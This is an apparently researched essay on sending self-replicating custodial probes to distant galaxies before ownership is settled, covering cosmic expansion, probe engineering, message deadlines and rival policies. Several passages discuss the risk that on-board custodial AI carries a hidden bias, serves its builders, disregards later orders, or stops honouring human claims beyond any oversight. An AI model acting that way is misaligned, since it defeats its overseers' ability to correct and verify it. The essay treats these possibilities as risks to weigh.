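# Launching Space Settlement Probes in Trust Before Ownership Is Decided

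## Receding galaxies and self-replicating probes

The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from the Earth, and the farthest are already beyond the reach of anything that could leave today. Nobody owns the galaxies still within reach. Space law bars states from claiming territory, but no institution has the authority to decide who may use another galaxy, or for what. One proposal is to send self-replicating probes (spacecraft that use local material to build industry and copies of themselves) to keep each region in custody until people have settled on an owner or a use. Custody means physically holding a region with a duty to preserve it and hand it over, and no right to use it for the holder's own benefit. Whether the idea makes sense depends first on how the expansion works and what such probes could do.

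### Which galaxies remain in reach

The space between galaxies stretches at the same rate everywhere, so a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. In the late 1990s astronomers found that the stretching is speeding up, and cosmologists call the cause, whatever it is, dark energy. Galaxies can recede faster than light because the light-speed limit applies only to travel through space. Davis (2025) points out in *The Expanding Universe* that we still receive old light from most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, but the light they emit now will never reach us. Nothing that leaves the Earth now will ever reach those galaxies either.

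Ordinary distances are awkward for working out where that line lies, because they grow while the traveller is under way. Cosmologists therefore use comoving distance, which they measure on a grid that stretches with the universe. A galaxy that the expansion carries along keeps the same comoving distance for ever, and the figure equals its ordinary distance today. If *a*(*t*) is the size of the universe at time *t* relative to its size now, a traveller at speed *v* can cover a total comoving distance of

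$$\chi = \int_{\text{now}}^{\infty} \frac{v}{a(t)}\,dt .$$

Once the universe has doubled in size, a year of flight at light speed covers only half a light-year of the grid. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives the long-run doubling time as 12 billion years. Each further 12 billion years of flight then adds half as much distance as the previous 12 billion, so the total converges, like the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + .... For light that leaves today, the total is 16.5 billion light-years. This is the radius of the reachable universe, the region that something launched now at or just below light speed could ever reach. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies in it, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and about three of them become unreachable each year. The reachable galaxies beyond 14.4 billion light-years already recede faster than light, but a beam sent now can still reach them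 because the expansion carries the beam outward too once it has left.

The number of galaxies a craft can reach depends heavily on its speed. A craft that held a steady half of light speed would cover half of the 16.5 billion light-years, and because volume grows with the cube of the radius, it could reach only an eighth of the galaxies. A coasting craft would not get as far, because the expansion of space reduces its momentum. Ord estimates that this can cut the range by as much as half.

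Gravity keeps galaxies, and groups of neighbouring galaxies, from stretching apart as space expands. The Milky Way is bound to 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, and these will stay within reach indefinitely. Ord calculates that everything else will be out of reach in about 150 billion years. The natural unit for a plan to hold territory is therefore the bound group, since a probe that reaches one galaxy in a distant group can spread to the rest without hurry.

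All of this assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density, but Davis reports hints from two kinds of measurement that it may vary. The density is constant if *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, is exactly −1. Ord puts the measured value within about 10% of that, and shows that there is still a limit on how far probes can reach for any *w* between −1 and −1/3. The variation hinted at so far could therefore move the boundary but not remove it. If dark energy faded so much that *w* rose above −1/3 for good, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach, and most of the case for an early launch would disappear. If *w* were below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart even gravitationally bound groups of galaxies.

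### From launch to copies

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, traces the self-replicating machine to the writings of the mathematician John von Neumann, published posthumously in the 1960s. Such machines are attractive for space travel because they reduce its cost. As *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) explains, the sender pays only for the first generation, and later generations draw their energy and material from wherever they land.

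Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how such machines could travel between galaxies. They allowed any technology compatible with known physics, assuming that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does and that machines can do any task people can.

Rockets are very inefficient for launching the probes, so the design uses a launcher that stays in the solar system, either a coilgun (a long row of magnetic coils that accelerates the probe) or a laser or particle beam that pushes it. The power comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors around the Sun, which robots build from material mined on Mercury. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, and each collector they put into orbit provides more power for mining. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, including five years to process each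 batch of material, the robots would dismantle Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four. To reach 80% of light speed at a thousand times Earth's gravity, a probe would need a track about 40 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Then the probe coasts, for millions of years to nearby groups and for billions to most others. Intergalactic space is nearly empty, but at 99% of light speed a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume no shielding and send spares. The number of probes per galaxy that lets them expect one arrival is

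$$R = e^{dA\rho},$$

where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's frontal area and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. With a frontal area of one square centimetre, the longest trips at 99% of light speed need about 31 probes, which they round up to 40. At the lower speeds they send two.

The probe is heavy because it has to carry the rocket and fuel it needs for braking. The fuel needed grows steeply with the speed the rocket must shed. A fusion rocket needs a launch mass of almost 14 tonnes to stop a 30-gram replicator from 80% of light speed, and more than a billion tonnes to stop it from 99%. The study therefore pairs fission with 50% of light speed, fusion with 80% and antimatter with 99%. A magnetic sail, which brakes against the target galaxy's magnetic field, might save most of the fuel, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave it out to be cautious. They also leave out the slowing caused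 by the expansion of the universe, which would help most on the longest trips.

After landing, preferably on an asteroid, the replicator sets up solar collectors, extracts minerals and uses small tools to make bigger ones until it has a factory. The 30-gram figure rests on an analogy with living things, since a one-gram acorn grows into an oak that makes more acorns. At the other extreme, Armstrong and Sandberg use a figure of 500 tonnes from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, who worked through every stage of replication. His replicator would need 500 years to copy itself.

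The factory then builds a new swarm and launcher, and fires copies at the other stars of its galaxy almost simultaneously. Two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star, because each generation is launched directly at its targets instead of hopping from star to star. With so few generations, copying errors also have few chances to accumulate. Some critics have thought that such errors would be fatal, but *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that the probes could preserve their blueprints well enough to prevent fatal errors.

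### The six-hour figure

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of sunlight into usable power and that the launcher transfers half of this power to the probes. The last two columns show how long the whole swarm would have to devote all its power to launching probes.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Range (billion light-years) | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
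|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The table gives probe masses for the 30-gram replicator. The six hours in the title refer to the fusion case, which reaches 762 million galaxies. Reaching 4.13 billion requires antimatter, which takes less energy overall because the probes are so light, but nobody can make more than traces of it. Ord's figure of 20 billion is higher partly because it counts everything that light could reach, and partly because Ord assumes about twice as many galaxies per unit volume.

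Much of the calculation rests on settled physics, including the energy of a given mass at a given speed, the rocket equation and the Sun's output. But nobody has built a device that copies itself from raw rock, taken a planet apart or accelerated even a gram to a tenth of light speed. Opinions differ on how far off the replicator is. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* places large replicators within immediate human capacities. The engineer Alex Ellery, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), has 3D-printed electric motors of a kind that could in principle be made from extraterrestrial material, but this is still far from building a factory that makes motors, printers and chips.

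Launch energy rises only in proportion to the replicator's size, so even the 500-tonne version would take a trivial time to launch compared with the journey. The results are much more sensitive to dust and rocket efficiency, which Armstrong and Sandberg name as their most vulnerable assumptions, because both appear in an exponent. If the fusion rocket's exhaust were half as fast as they suppose, the probe's mass would rise from 15 tonnes to about 6 million, and the launch time from six hours to some 280 years. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, each galaxy would need some 700 trillion probes at 99% of light speed instead of 31. Armstrong and Sandberg think their dust figure is, if anything, too high, but the frontal area they assume is harder to defend. At the density of water, a 15-tonne probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre would be 150 kilometres long. A realistic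 fusion probe would be wider and would need the shielding that the study leaves out.

Some indirect evidence also counts against the whole scheme. If such probes take few resources to build and launch, another species should have sent some by now. Kipping calculates that near-light-speed probes would already fill half the universe if they had started from roughly one galaxy in a billion, and nobody has seen any. Technological species may be extremely rare, or some step in the sequence may not work. Armstrong and Sandberg consider whether technology has a low limit, but find that explanation strained because the limit would have to stop every species everywhere. The lack of sightings is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the probes suppress life wherever they go, observers will only find themselves in places the probes have missed.

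### Why the probes need their own intelligence

Ord calculates that even at light speed, it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion years, about seven times the present age of the universe, to reach 99% of them. At 99% of light speed, a probe's clocks would run seven times slower, but its parts would still have billions of years in which to fail. Power would also be scarce. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years and would still give off heat on arrival, but a tonne of it produces only about a tenth of a watt.

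A probe that stays dormant for the whole trip preserves its parts but cannot repair itself or steer, while one that stays active wears out. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on a cargo that is inert in flight but also credit the probe with self-repair, and 30 grams leaves little room for both. A more believable probe would be dormant for long stretches, reactivate to check its stored data against spare copies, and carry raw material and a small workshop for remaking failed parts. It would be far heavier. With a one-tonne payload, the six hours in the fusion case would become about 23 years, which the plan can easily accommodate.

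The probe must be able to steer before it lands, because the people who aim it cannot know exactly where its target will be. Light from a galaxy now 11 billion light-years away has been travelling for almost 8 billion years, and even a light-speed probe that left today would need about 19 billion more to get there. The launch crew would be aiming with an image of the galaxy as it was some 27 billion years before the probe arrives. In that time, a galaxy drifting at 300 kilometres per second relative to the general expansion moves millions of light-years, many times its own width. The probe would have to watch its target during the approach and correct its course early, while a small sideways push was still enough.

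A probe also could not ask home for help and get a reply unless its galaxy was close enough. If it flies at nearly light speed and sends its question on arrival, the outward trip, the question and the reply must together fit into 16.5 billion light-years of comoving distance. The galaxy can therefore be at most 5.5 billion light-years away, and only one reachable galaxy in 27 is that close. From most reachable galaxies, the probe could not even report its arrival. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that once the settlers' net speed exceeds about 26% of light speed, most of the volume they finally occupy can never signal the home galaxy. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson found that for very fast probes, seven galaxies in eight can never send a message back.

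An AI on board has to make every decision that calls for judgement during the journey or at the destination, such as which star to brake towards, which rock to mine, and how to build a factory from minerals that nobody at home has examined. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermis Nor a Paradox* (2016) records that when the physicist Frank Tipler made the case for such probes in 1980, their specification already included "intelligence comparable to the human level". Storing such an AI would be easy. A gram of storage as dense as DNA holds about 10²¹ bits, and Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a few grams would hold both the AI and its blueprints. On a custodial probe, the AI would also have to apply its instructions about what to hold, and for whom, to situations that the writers of those instructions did not foresee.

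## The argument for launching first and deciding ownership later

People who could build such probes would have to choose whether to send them before or after settling who owns the destinations. The case for sending them first needs five premises:

1. Delay loses something that matters.
2. A fair or wise decision about ownership takes time.
3. A probe can possess a region without giving anyone title to it, title being the recognised right to decide on a region's use and to exclude others.
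4. Builders can make the probe a neutral custodian, one whose presence improves no claimant's chance of getting title or use, and other people can check that they have done so.
5. Later decisions can reach the probe, and it will obey them.

If all five premises are true, launching early preserves access to galaxies that a delay would put out of reach, without making any claimant worse off. Published discussions mostly address one or two of these premises at a time, so the full argument given here is a reconstruction.

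### How the idea developed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that each year without advanced technology and space settlement is an enormous loss, because a vast number of happy lives go unlived. He concluded that safety should still come before speed, because with so much at stake, even a small rise in the chance that settlement ever happens is worth a long delay. By this reasoning, an early launch is acceptable only if it does not make the eventual outcome less secure.

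Custody would also prevent only part of the loss that worried Bostrom. It can stop a galaxy from becoming unreachable, but the stars in a region under custody would still burn without benefiting anyone until an instruction arrives.

A 2012 argument added a mechanism for leaving decisions until after launch. It concerns two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. One wants to fill its galaxies with good lives, and the other wants only to expand. The second spends nothing on anything else, but the first can expand almost as fast by leaving the good lives until the frontier has moved on. The extra instructions might add a billionth to a probe's stored data and slow it by a trillionth, leaving it a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. The instructions could specify what to build, or they could tell the probes to obey later orders. Launching in trust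 relies on the second option, although the 2012 argument did not address whose orders the probes should obey.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gave a reason for sending the orders late. Ord proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low, stable level, and then take time to work out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. Ord called this period the Long Reflection. *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a hostile response, collects estimates of how long this period would last. Ord suggests centuries or more, other philosophers tens of thousands of years, and William MacAskill perhaps a million.

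The idea of launching first and deciding ownership later came up in a 2021 online discussion about separating deliberation from competition. Under the original proposal, AI systems would compete for resources on people's behalf while the people worked out what they wanted. One participant pointed out that ships racing to claim galaxies would soon lose contact with one another, and suggested the option of deliberating at home and beaming instructions to the ships. The researcher behind the proposal thought this would be a fairly painless fallback but doubted that anyone would need it, because minds running on advanced computers might think a million times faster than people do and could make the main bargains before any ship left the solar system. The researcher's main worry about the fallback was that anyone who took over the authority at home could also endanger the settlers.

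The participant replied that biological humans are far slower and might still be deliberating when the fastest ships were ready. The researcher accepted this and guessed that quick early agreements would protect the holdings of people who wanted longer to think. Such agreements would serve much the same purpose as custody, but people would make them before the launch.

### What follows if a premise fails

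If delay loses little, people can decide ownership before launching. The expansion of the universe is a weak reason to hurry, since waiting even a million years would lose only about three million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Rivals are a better reason, because if whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a society that waits may lose far more to one that launches sooner. But this supports custody only if the probes that arrive first can defend what they find against later arrivals.

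The argument for launching first works only if a good decision about ownership takes long enough for the losses from waiting to mount up. If it takes only a few years, people can decide first and then launch probes that already have an owner. The more AI speeds up deliberation, the less loss is prevented by launching the probes in trust.

If possession gives title, or the power to decide what happens regardless of title, the launch settles ownership in favour of whoever controls the probes. People would do better to argue about that openly before the launch.

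The plan can still work if the custodian is slightly biased, because claimants who know about the bias can bargain for compensation before the launch. A hidden bias is much worse. It might not become apparent until the probes failed to follow a decision about ownership, and from most reachable galaxies, news of that failure could never reach home.

If a probe obeys its builders but no later decision reaches it, ownership goes to whoever its default rule names, so the people who wrote that rule made the decision before launch. If the probe disregards later decisions, nobody on Earth decides who owns what it settles. Later decisions might also reach probes bound for some galaxies but not others, because a message from home can catch up with a probe only if it is sent early enough, and the deadline comes soonest for the most distant galaxies. The same fleet could then hold nearby galaxies in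 trust while giving the most distant ones outright to whoever the default rule names.

Launching is also harder to reverse than waiting. If one of the premises proves false, a society cannot recall the probes it has already launched. A society that waits can still launch later, and loses only the galaxies that have moved out of reach in the meantime.

### Leaving settlers to govern themselves

One rival policy is to make no common decision and let settlers go where they like, keep what they can reach and run their own affairs. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, calls this "galactic anarchy".

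Supporters can argue that the distances between galaxies rule out a central government that punishes offences after the fact. If one galaxy conquered another, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they would have little reason to go to war when they could strengthen their own defences. Self-government could still be peaceful under defence dominance, where holding a star system or galaxy takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Settlers would try many kinds of society, so one bad plan made on Earth could not ruin them all. They would also not need a neutral custodian or messages from Earth.

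Forethought accepts that defence dominance might keep the peace, but names three dangers that would remain. Settlers might burn whole stars to reach the next claim slightly sooner. A reckless society might set off a physical catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light, if physics allows one. A cruel society might create enormous suffering that its neighbours could not stop. The first danger is the most doubtful, since nobody knows how much speed burning a star would add, and the incentive fades once few unclaimed galaxies are left. The other two are hard to dismiss because so many galaxies could produce a reckless or cruel society. If each had one chance in a billion of doing so, 20 billion galaxies would produce about 20 such societies.

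Forethought would put an AI enforcer of a few universal rules on every probe, and accepts that launches might have to wait until people had thought carefully about the rules. Custodial probes would carry no settlers, so as long as they obeyed, they would hold off the dangers of societies going wrong, but they would not by themselves end the race to launch.

Self-government would also decide ownership, because the people with the first and largest launchers would take the most.

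### Dividing the galaxies before launch

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Humans and AI systems then decide together how to divide space. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writers moved the scenario's galaxy auctions into an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because they feared the subject would put off policymakers in Washington.

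The critique *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* describes the scheme as giving people claims on space resources that they can sell, perhaps after a waiting period, while 10% of resources go to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also raises the possibility of releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

A firm division has a large advantage over custody because it gives people less to fight over. The supplement raises the concern that if people expect bargaining power to determine the shares, they will spend the years of fastest AI progress competing for it when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. Custody leaves the shares undecided, which gives people longer to compete. Under a firm division, owners could also send probes that openly serve them, so nobody would have to build a neutral one.

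The critique's main objection is to the scheme's timing, which would base permanent holdings on the wealth people happened to have when advanced AI arrived. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one, and a mind that runs on computers could use the extra energy to live longer. Letting people sell their claims could make the inequality worse. When Russia privatised its state companies, ordinary citizens received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

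One remedy in the critique is to forbid sales. Another is to allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light-years to some later contest or civic process. A radius of 1,000 light-years covers only a small part of the Milky Way, so every other galaxy would remain unallocated. This is close to launching in trust, but it includes no trustee to hold the outer shells in the meantime.

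An early sale might not last anyway. Suppose buyers valued all the reachable galaxies as highly as everything people own today, roughly $500 trillion. Each galaxy would then cost $25,000. If galaxies sold for a small fraction of that, a government a thousand years later could easily call the sale unfair and reverse it.

If states received fixed shares, a dictator could also hold one indefinitely, control everyone who ever lived there, and use AI systems to keep them loyal to one ideology. Supporters of a division reply that it could come with universal bans on slavery and torture. Those bans would need a definition of torture that covers unfamiliar kinds of mind, and they would not stop indoctrination. Custody grants the dictator nothing at first, which leaves time for the regime to fall, but a regime that survived until ownership was decided would press the same claim then.

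All such schemes assume that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence, an assumption *On Owning Galaxies* rejects as a failure of imagination. The objection applies as much to custody as to early shares, because both need AI systems to keep honouring human claims once they are powerful enough to ignore them.

### Waiting until reflection is done

Ord judges any bold step that may be irreversible by whether people are confident enough in the broad shape of their goal. A custodial launch leaves the use of each galaxy open, but it is itself bold and irreversible, because it sends self-copying machines to billions of galaxies. Someone who concluded after long thought that most of space should stay untouched would not want the probes there at all.

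The essay *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) uses the record of past societies to argue for waiting to decide ownership. If people had reached the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. Each generation has thought itself free of errors on that scale, and there is little reason to believe that the current one is free of them.

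The essay also shows that a small difference between ethical theories can change whether a population counts as good or bad. Totalism, one of the main theories of population ethics, values a population by adding up everyone's welfare. A critical-level theory instead adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. If the threshold is one unit, a billion people with half a unit each have a value of plus 500 million under totalism and minus 500 million under the critical-level theory. A society that settled space according to the wrong theory could spend billions of years making things worse.

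A custodial probe would not have to choose between the two theories, so this argument is no objection to custody as long as later orders arrive and the probe obeys them. The essay raises a stronger objection when it predicts that AI could get through more reflection in a few years than people could in a thousand. If that is right, people can decide before launching and lose almost nothing by waiting, without having to trust a custodian.

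*Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* argues against waiting at all. It argues that small local choices add up within decades to changes that nobody could realistically reverse, so a ban on irreversible change would require something very like a world government. People would grow used to a static society, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. These objections are serious when applied to freezing a whole civilisation for centuries, but much weaker against a ban on launches beyond the solar system, which would leave the rest of life free to change. The paper also accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas for a limited time.

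Other critics doubt that people would think well while they waited. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that limits on physical progress could undermine rationality and the capacity for moral progress. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* argues that long chains of reasoning go astray unless people test them against the world, because each step may be wrong. The commenter adds that people might die out before they finish reflecting, and therefore favors reflecting while expanding and opposes any reflection that delays expansion for long.

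Kao, in a comment on an online forum, suggests that travellers reflect during the journey, which would last long enough. Those who decided that settlement was wrong could turn back or, at worst, destroy themselves. The small probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's design could not turn back, because they carry only enough fuel to stop once. They could destroy themselves, but travellers on different ships could not confer and might reach different verdicts. Custody with orders from home at least allows a single decision.

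Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes a modest way to secure a delay. New space laws or treaties could include a clause that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or permits it only for verified scientific purposes. Few governments expect such travel soon, so the clause might meet little resistance. A custodial fleet would not count as science, so it would need international agreement.

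The same essay recommends temporary commitments where people do not yet know enough to choose well, and includes the use of space resources as one such case. Its model is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped bring in countries other than the United States. Talks on permanent terms opened after five years, and those terms came into force four years later. Launching in trust would also be an interim arrangement, but if the talks on permanent terms failed, the probes would already be on their way.

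## What waiting costs and how long a decision can be postponed

How much a society loses by settling ownership before it launches depends on how fast the reachable universe shrinks. For light that leaves home at time *t*, the comoving range is

$$R(t)=\int_{t}^{\infty}\frac{c}{a(t')}\,dt' ,$$

or 16.5 billion light-years today. Waiting cuts off the beginning of the integral. Because *a* is 1 today, each year of waiting takes one light-year off *R*. The number of galaxies in reach goes with the cube of *R*, so the share lost each year is

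$$\frac{3}{R}=\frac{3}{16.5\text{ billion}}\approx\frac{1}{5.5\text{ billion}} .$$

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. The table counts losses out of 17.5 billion galaxies, which Ord rounds up to 20 billion.

| Delay | Share of galaxies lost | Galaxies lost | Ord's published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 55 million | 320 | none |
| 1 million years | 0.018% | 3.2 million | 0.02% |
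| 100 million years | 1.8% | 320 million | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 17% | 2.9 billion | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 83% | 14.5 billion | 80% |

The second and third columns follow from Ord's formula for the expansion. For short delays, multiplying the yearly loss by the number of years is accurate enough. In a billion years the universe grows by 7%, so light covers a little less than a billion light-years of the grid, and *R* falls from 16.5 billion to 15.5 billion. The cube of 15.5/16.5 is about 0.83, so about a sixth is lost.

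In the 2021 online discussion of launching before deciding, the researcher who made the original proposal guessed that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the total value. That is five times the loss from expansion, but at that rate a century of delay would lose only one part in 10 million.

Ord doubts that the starlight wasted while waiting matters much. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole turns 5.7% of it into light, so an owner with the right technology could do without the lost starlight. An owner who wanted to run computers might even prefer to start late. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and in 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be a trillionth of what it is now. Ord notes that other researchers have questioned how much this would help. If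 waiting does help, a galaxy left idle in custody for billions of years loses very little value.

### Speed counts for more than an early start

A ship that leaves later can arrive first if it is faster. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the condition for a trip of length *L* at speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂:

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1}-\frac{1}{v_2}\right) > \text{delay}.$$

Over a billion light-years, at close to light speed, a gain of one part in a billion is worth a year's wait.

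Waiting for faster probes is an even better trade for a society that cares about how many galaxies it reaches and not about when, so such a society should take whatever time it needs to build the fastest probes it can. A probe that holds a constant speed has a range proportional to both its speed and *R*, so raising the speed by a fraction *T*/*R* makes up for a delay of *T* years. A century of research has to raise the speed by only one part in 165 million, and a million years of research by only 0.006%. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, going from 80% to 99% of light speed puts more than five times as many galaxies in range, and a society could wait more than nine billion years for that improvement and still reach more galaxies than if it had launched immediately at 80%.

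Scaling range in proportion to speed, however, overstates how far slow probes can travel, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting craft. Sandberg reports a numerical calculation by Armstrong in which a probe launched at half the speed of light travels 4.0 billion light-years, rather than the 7.7 billion that simple scaling predicts. Simple scaling therefore overstates the number of galaxies the probe can reach by a factor of about seven. The overstatement falls to a factor of about four at 80% of light speed, and to about 50% at 99%.

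Stopping to relaunch recovers most of the loss. With one stop every billion years, the half-speed probe would reach 7.5 billion light-years. But each stop requires building a launcher from material that someone will later own, so the custody terms would have to allow it.

Sandberg also shows that a group can reach a distant target sooner by first gathering resources close to home. In one example, a group uses 80% of a solar system's resources on a dash to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it left at once, but only 214 if it first collected material from nearby stars. A society still deliberating about other galaxies could similarly use the time to build up industry at home.

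### The last date for an instruction

Launching in trust also needs a decision to reach the probes. A light-speed message can reach a galaxy at comoving distance *d* only if it leaves home while *R*(*t*) is still larger than *d*. The instruction deadline is therefore the date on which

$$R(t)=d .$$

The table gives this date for three distances, again calculated from Ord's formula, along with the date a probe would land if it left today at almost light speed.

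| Distance today (light-years) | Last instruction can leave home | Probe lands |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 20 billion years from now | 6 billion years from now |
| 10 billion | 8.4 billion years from now | 16 billion years from now |
| 15 billion | 1.6 billion years from now | 41 billion years from now |

If a probe's destination is 5 billion light-years away, home can still send it orders for some 14 billion years after it lands. At 10 billion light-years, the deadline for sending orders passes more than seven billion years before the probe lands. The deadline and the landing coincide at *R*/2, about 8.2 billion light-years, and seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that distance.

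*R*/2 is also the greatest distance from which a near-light-speed probe can report home. Beyond that, people at home can send the probe instructions but will never learn whether it followed them. Other probes in neighbouring galaxies could watch it, but their reports could not reach home either, since no relay is faster than light.

Slower fleets stay easier to hear from, because they never get as far. For a fleet that advances at a steady fraction *v* of light speed, Olson treats *R* as a budget that travel and messages use up:

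$$\frac{d}{v}+nd=R ,$$

where *n* is the number of messages that can pass between the probe and home, one after the other, once the probe has landed. With *n* = 1, the share of the fleet's final territory that can never report home is 42% at a fifth of light speed and 70% at half. Close to home the limit hardly matters. NGC 300, a galaxy about 6 million light-years away, could exchange some 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light-years, about 70.

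An instruction can also reach a probe before it lands. If the home civilization decides a century after launch, its message catches up with a probe travelling at 99% of light speed about 10,000 years into the flight. The probe is then still near enough to confirm receipt, even if it is heading for a galaxy from which it can never report. A decision that takes a million years catches the same probe after roughly 100 million years. The probe would have to be listening when the message arrived, which conflicts with keeping it dormant to preserve its parts. Otherwise the senders would have to keep transmitting until the message was sure to arrive after the landing. For a galaxy 10 billion light-years away, that would take about 100 million years.

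The practical deadline comes well before the theoretical one. A message sent at the exact deadline would never arrive. One sent to the galaxy 10 billion light-years away, a billion years before that galaxy's deadline, would take about 50 billion years to arrive, and the expansion would stretch its wavelength 18-fold on the way. Very late deadlines are also uncertain, because small differences in the assumed expansion rate add up over time. With Ord's parameters, a message sent 86 billion years from now can reach galaxies currently within 112 million light-years. *The expanding universe: an introduction* (2017) puts the limit at 92 million. Custody terms that named a cut-off date would therefore need a generous margin.

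None of this puts much pressure on the people deliberating. Even if they took a million years, they would miss the deadline for only 0.018% of the reachable galaxies. The distances limit their ability to supervise the probes far more than the time they have to deliberate.

### How much custody gains over waiting

Suppose people need *T* years to decide who owns what. They can launch custodial probes now and send the decision after them, or wait *T* years and launch probes that already have owners. If both fleets fly at the same speed, they can reach the same galaxies, except for a thin shell at the edge of the early fleet's range that the later fleet can't reach. Custody saves only that shell from the expansion of the universe, and for a century of deliberation the shell contains one galaxy in 55 million.

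Custody gains galaxies that people can still decide about only because messages travel faster than probes. If the probes flew at exactly the speed of light, the early fleet would reach everything within *R*(0), but a decision sent after *T* years would reach only as far as *R*(*T*), the same limit as for a fleet launched then. Every galaxy in the shell between *R*(*T*) and *R*(0) would therefore fall under the default rule. A probe that starts at 99% of light speed and then coasts has a range well short of *R*(0), and for more than two billion years after launch, a message sent from home could still reach every galaxy the probe can.

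The late fleet may well be faster, though. If a century of further work makes it faster by one part in 165 million, it reaches the whole shell and launching early gains nothing. This objection weakens only when engineers have almost nothing left to improve. Even going from a steady 99% of light speed to light speed would add enough range to offset a wait of about 165 million years.

A small added risk of losing everything, for instance because the probes turn out to serve their builders, would also outweigh the gain from launching before a decision. If deciding takes a century, launching early is worthwhile only if the added risk is below one in 55 million, and if it takes a million years, the threshold is one in 5,500. Nobody has shown how to build an AI that people could trust to that degree over billions of years.

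Sending custodial probes only to the shell would reduce the danger. If people expected the decision to take a million years, they would need early probes for about 3 million galaxies near the edge of the range and could leave the other 99.98% alone until they had decided. But a probe bound for the edge of its range arrives so late that its reports can never reach home, whatever its speed. Nobody at home could therefore ever check on the custodians in the galaxies where custody does better than waiting.

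So the expansion of the universe gives people very little reason to launch in trust unless they expect to deliberate for many millions of years. Any stronger case has to rest on some other risk of waiting.

### Rival launches

If someone else launches first, their head start matters less than it seems, for the same reason that a short delay loses little. Olson compares a group whose probes travel at 50% of light speed with a competitor whose probes are one percentage point faster. The competitor's probes need 100,000 fewer years to reach the nearest large galaxy, so it would not matter if the first group had launched a thousand years earlier. A society worried about rivals should therefore develop a fast launch system first. Once both sides have reached the highest speed that dust and radiation allow, a later fleet cannot overtake an earlier one, so the launch date does matter.

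Waiting also has to be enforced for as long as it lasts. Olson imagines a world that rejects settlement for 1,000 years and then lapses long enough for someone to release a single probe. The universe ends up the same as if the world had never objected. Olson concludes that committed opponents of settlement would have to send probes of their own, which would use few resources and do nothing except stop others from settling. They would be much like custodial probes without a beneficiary, and they would have to travel at close to the top speed so that a faster fleet couldn't get there first.

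### Other civilisations

Civilisations elsewhere may be expanding too, and no agreement on Earth can make them wait. The best-known estimate comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which tries to explain why humanity seems to have appeared early. Some stars will burn for trillions of years, so if advanced life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear long after now. The paper's explanation is that "loud" civilisations spread fast, visibly change the regions they take and prevent newcomers from arising there, so any civilisation that finds the universe empty must have appeared before it filled up.

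Hanson and colleagues' model has three parameters. They take the number of unlikely steps from the history of life on Earth, and set how often loud civilisations arise by treating the present as a typical date for one to start. They infer that these civilisations expand quickly because we see none in the sky, whereas slowly growing regions would look large and people would probably have noticed one. On these assumptions, loud civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

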